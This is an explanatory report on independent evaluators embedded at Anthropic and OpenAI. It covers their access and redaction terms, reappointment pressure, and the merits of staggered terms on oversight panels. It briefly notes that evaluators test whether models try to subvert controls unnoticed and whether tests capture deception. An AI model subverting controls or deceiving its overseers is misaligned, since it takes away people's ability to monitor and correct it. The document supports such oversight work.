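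Evaluators' closeness to the companies is a more serious problem. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR now has an agreement with OpenAI as well, so it could rotate evaluators between companies, as bank supervisors rotate staff between banks. However, each evaluator who moved would carry one company's secrets into its main rival's offices. Few people have the necessary skills, so frequent moves would also leave both companies with evaluators who were still learning how things work there.

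METR's right to publish is now stronger. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the earlier review, although it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under the October terms Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic decides what falls into each category.

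METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much those details matter. It discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the October announcement describes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

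As evaluators see more evidence, readers may be able to check less of it, so they have to take more of METR's judgement on trust. This makes it more important that Anthropic cannot easily replace METR with a friendlier evaluator. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. An obvious provision to include would be a guaranteed term that the company could cut short only with a public body's consent. Data protection officers at EU institutions already have roughly this protection.

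### OpenAI's short pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) describes the programme that followed, which brings in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each for a limited task. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

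Two of the evaluators have published their periods of access, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Four months, for a team of six | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **Task** | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
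| **Access** | At first, selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| **Publication** | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | One report under Transluce's control; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay out |

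METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's first task is to analyse what happens inside models during training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

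Periods this short carry little risk of closeness from long service, but inexperience is a bigger risk. Italian audit firms produced weaker work for three years after a change of auditor. A focused study of a few models is much simpler than the audit of a large company, but six weeks still leaves little time to discover which questions to ask.

The pilot is also a nearly pure case of the reappointment problem. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The six weeks end in mid-January, so Transluce will be writing up its findings about OpenAI while it depends on OpenAI for the next, more valuable stage. Transluce takes no payment, which helps, but evaluators want access most.

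Transluce has secured some protection. It will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can say if redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. OpenAI could strengthen this protection by agreeing to the terms of the 2027 assessment before it reads the first report.

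Each person Transluce sends also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company that may reject individuals can keep out a known critic without refusing the organisation. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are relevant when reviewers hope for a later job. That hope is realistic in a field where OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

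Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule guards against publishing rumours as findings, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence least likely to be documented. Employees may also already be cautious after the three dismissals in October.

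In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is normal for security flaws, but if an evaluator has access for six weeks, the delay could easily outlast it, and she would be unable to check whether the fix had worked.

### Staggered terms

A panel whose members' terms end at different times is less vulnerable to inexperience and pressure than one person is. Suppose a group of hospitals sets up a three-member panel to oversee its AI tools, with three-year terms and one seat changing each January. To start the cycle, the first members need terms of one, two and three years. The table shows how many years each member has served just after each change.

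| January | Seat A | Seat B | Seat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 0 (new) | 1 | 1 |
| 2029 | 1 | 0 (new) | 2 |
| 2030 | 2 | 1 | 0 (new) |
| 2031 | 0 (new) | 2 | 1 |

From 2028 on, two members always have at least a year's experience, as long as nobody leaves early. Staggering avoids a year in which every member is new, though average experience over a full cycle is 1.5 years, the same as if all three members changed together. The average on the staggered panel moves only between one and two years, while on a panel that changes all at once it ranges from zero to three.

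Staggering the terms also slows down anyone who wants to pack the panel. A new chief executive who fills seats as they become vacant needs two Januaries to choose a majority, so she must wait at least a year. If all the terms ended together, she might be able to replace everyone in her first week.

Vacancies quickly upset this pattern. Suppose the member in seat B, the most experienced of the three, resigns in March 2031. Seat A's member has served for two months and seat C's for 14, so only one remaining member has a year's experience. If the replacement serves out the rest of the term, until December 2031, the pattern recovers in January. But few good candidates will want a nine-month job, especially if the rules forbid reappointment. If the replacement instead gets a new three-year term from April, seats A and B will both change hands in early 2034, three months apart, and every three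 years after that until someone resets the dates. The best compromise is probably to let the replacement finish the short term and then serve one full term.

Early departures are common enough that the hospitals should plan for them. If each of the three members has a 10% chance of leaving early in any year, the chance that nobody leaves early over three years is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the rotation would probably be disrupted before its first cycle ended.

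Slow appointments do more damage than resignations. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, has three members with staggered seven-year terms that cannot be renewed. In January 2017 it fell to one member, too few to decide cases. The last member stayed for the extra year that the law allows after a term ends and left in early 2019. The terms had worked as designed, but the president and the Senate had not filled the seats, so the board had no members. It could not decide cases again until March 2022, when more than 3,500 were waiting.

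Letting members stay until a successor arrives keeps a panel running, but it gives them more reason to please the appointing authority. A member is secure during her term. Once it expires, the authority can end her service on any day by naming a successor, or prolong it by doing nothing. The board limits this period to a year, but that can leave the seat empty. The hospitals could avoid both problems by selecting each new member six months before her term begins and having her attend meetings without a vote. She would then take her seat on time, with some experience, and would be available if someone resigned.

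Two of the five original trustees of Anthropic's trust had left by April 2024, and it operated with three until June 2025. Trustees serve one-year terms and no outside body appoints them, so those three were choosing both their own successors and the people to fill the empty seats.

If the Commission appoints all 60 experts to the EU's scientific panel on the same day, their two-year terms will all end on the same day. Renewing most of them would preserve the panel's experience, but nearly every member would be hoping for the Commission's favour at the same time. The Commission could avoid this by renewing half of the first group for one year and half for two, after which 30 terms would end each year.
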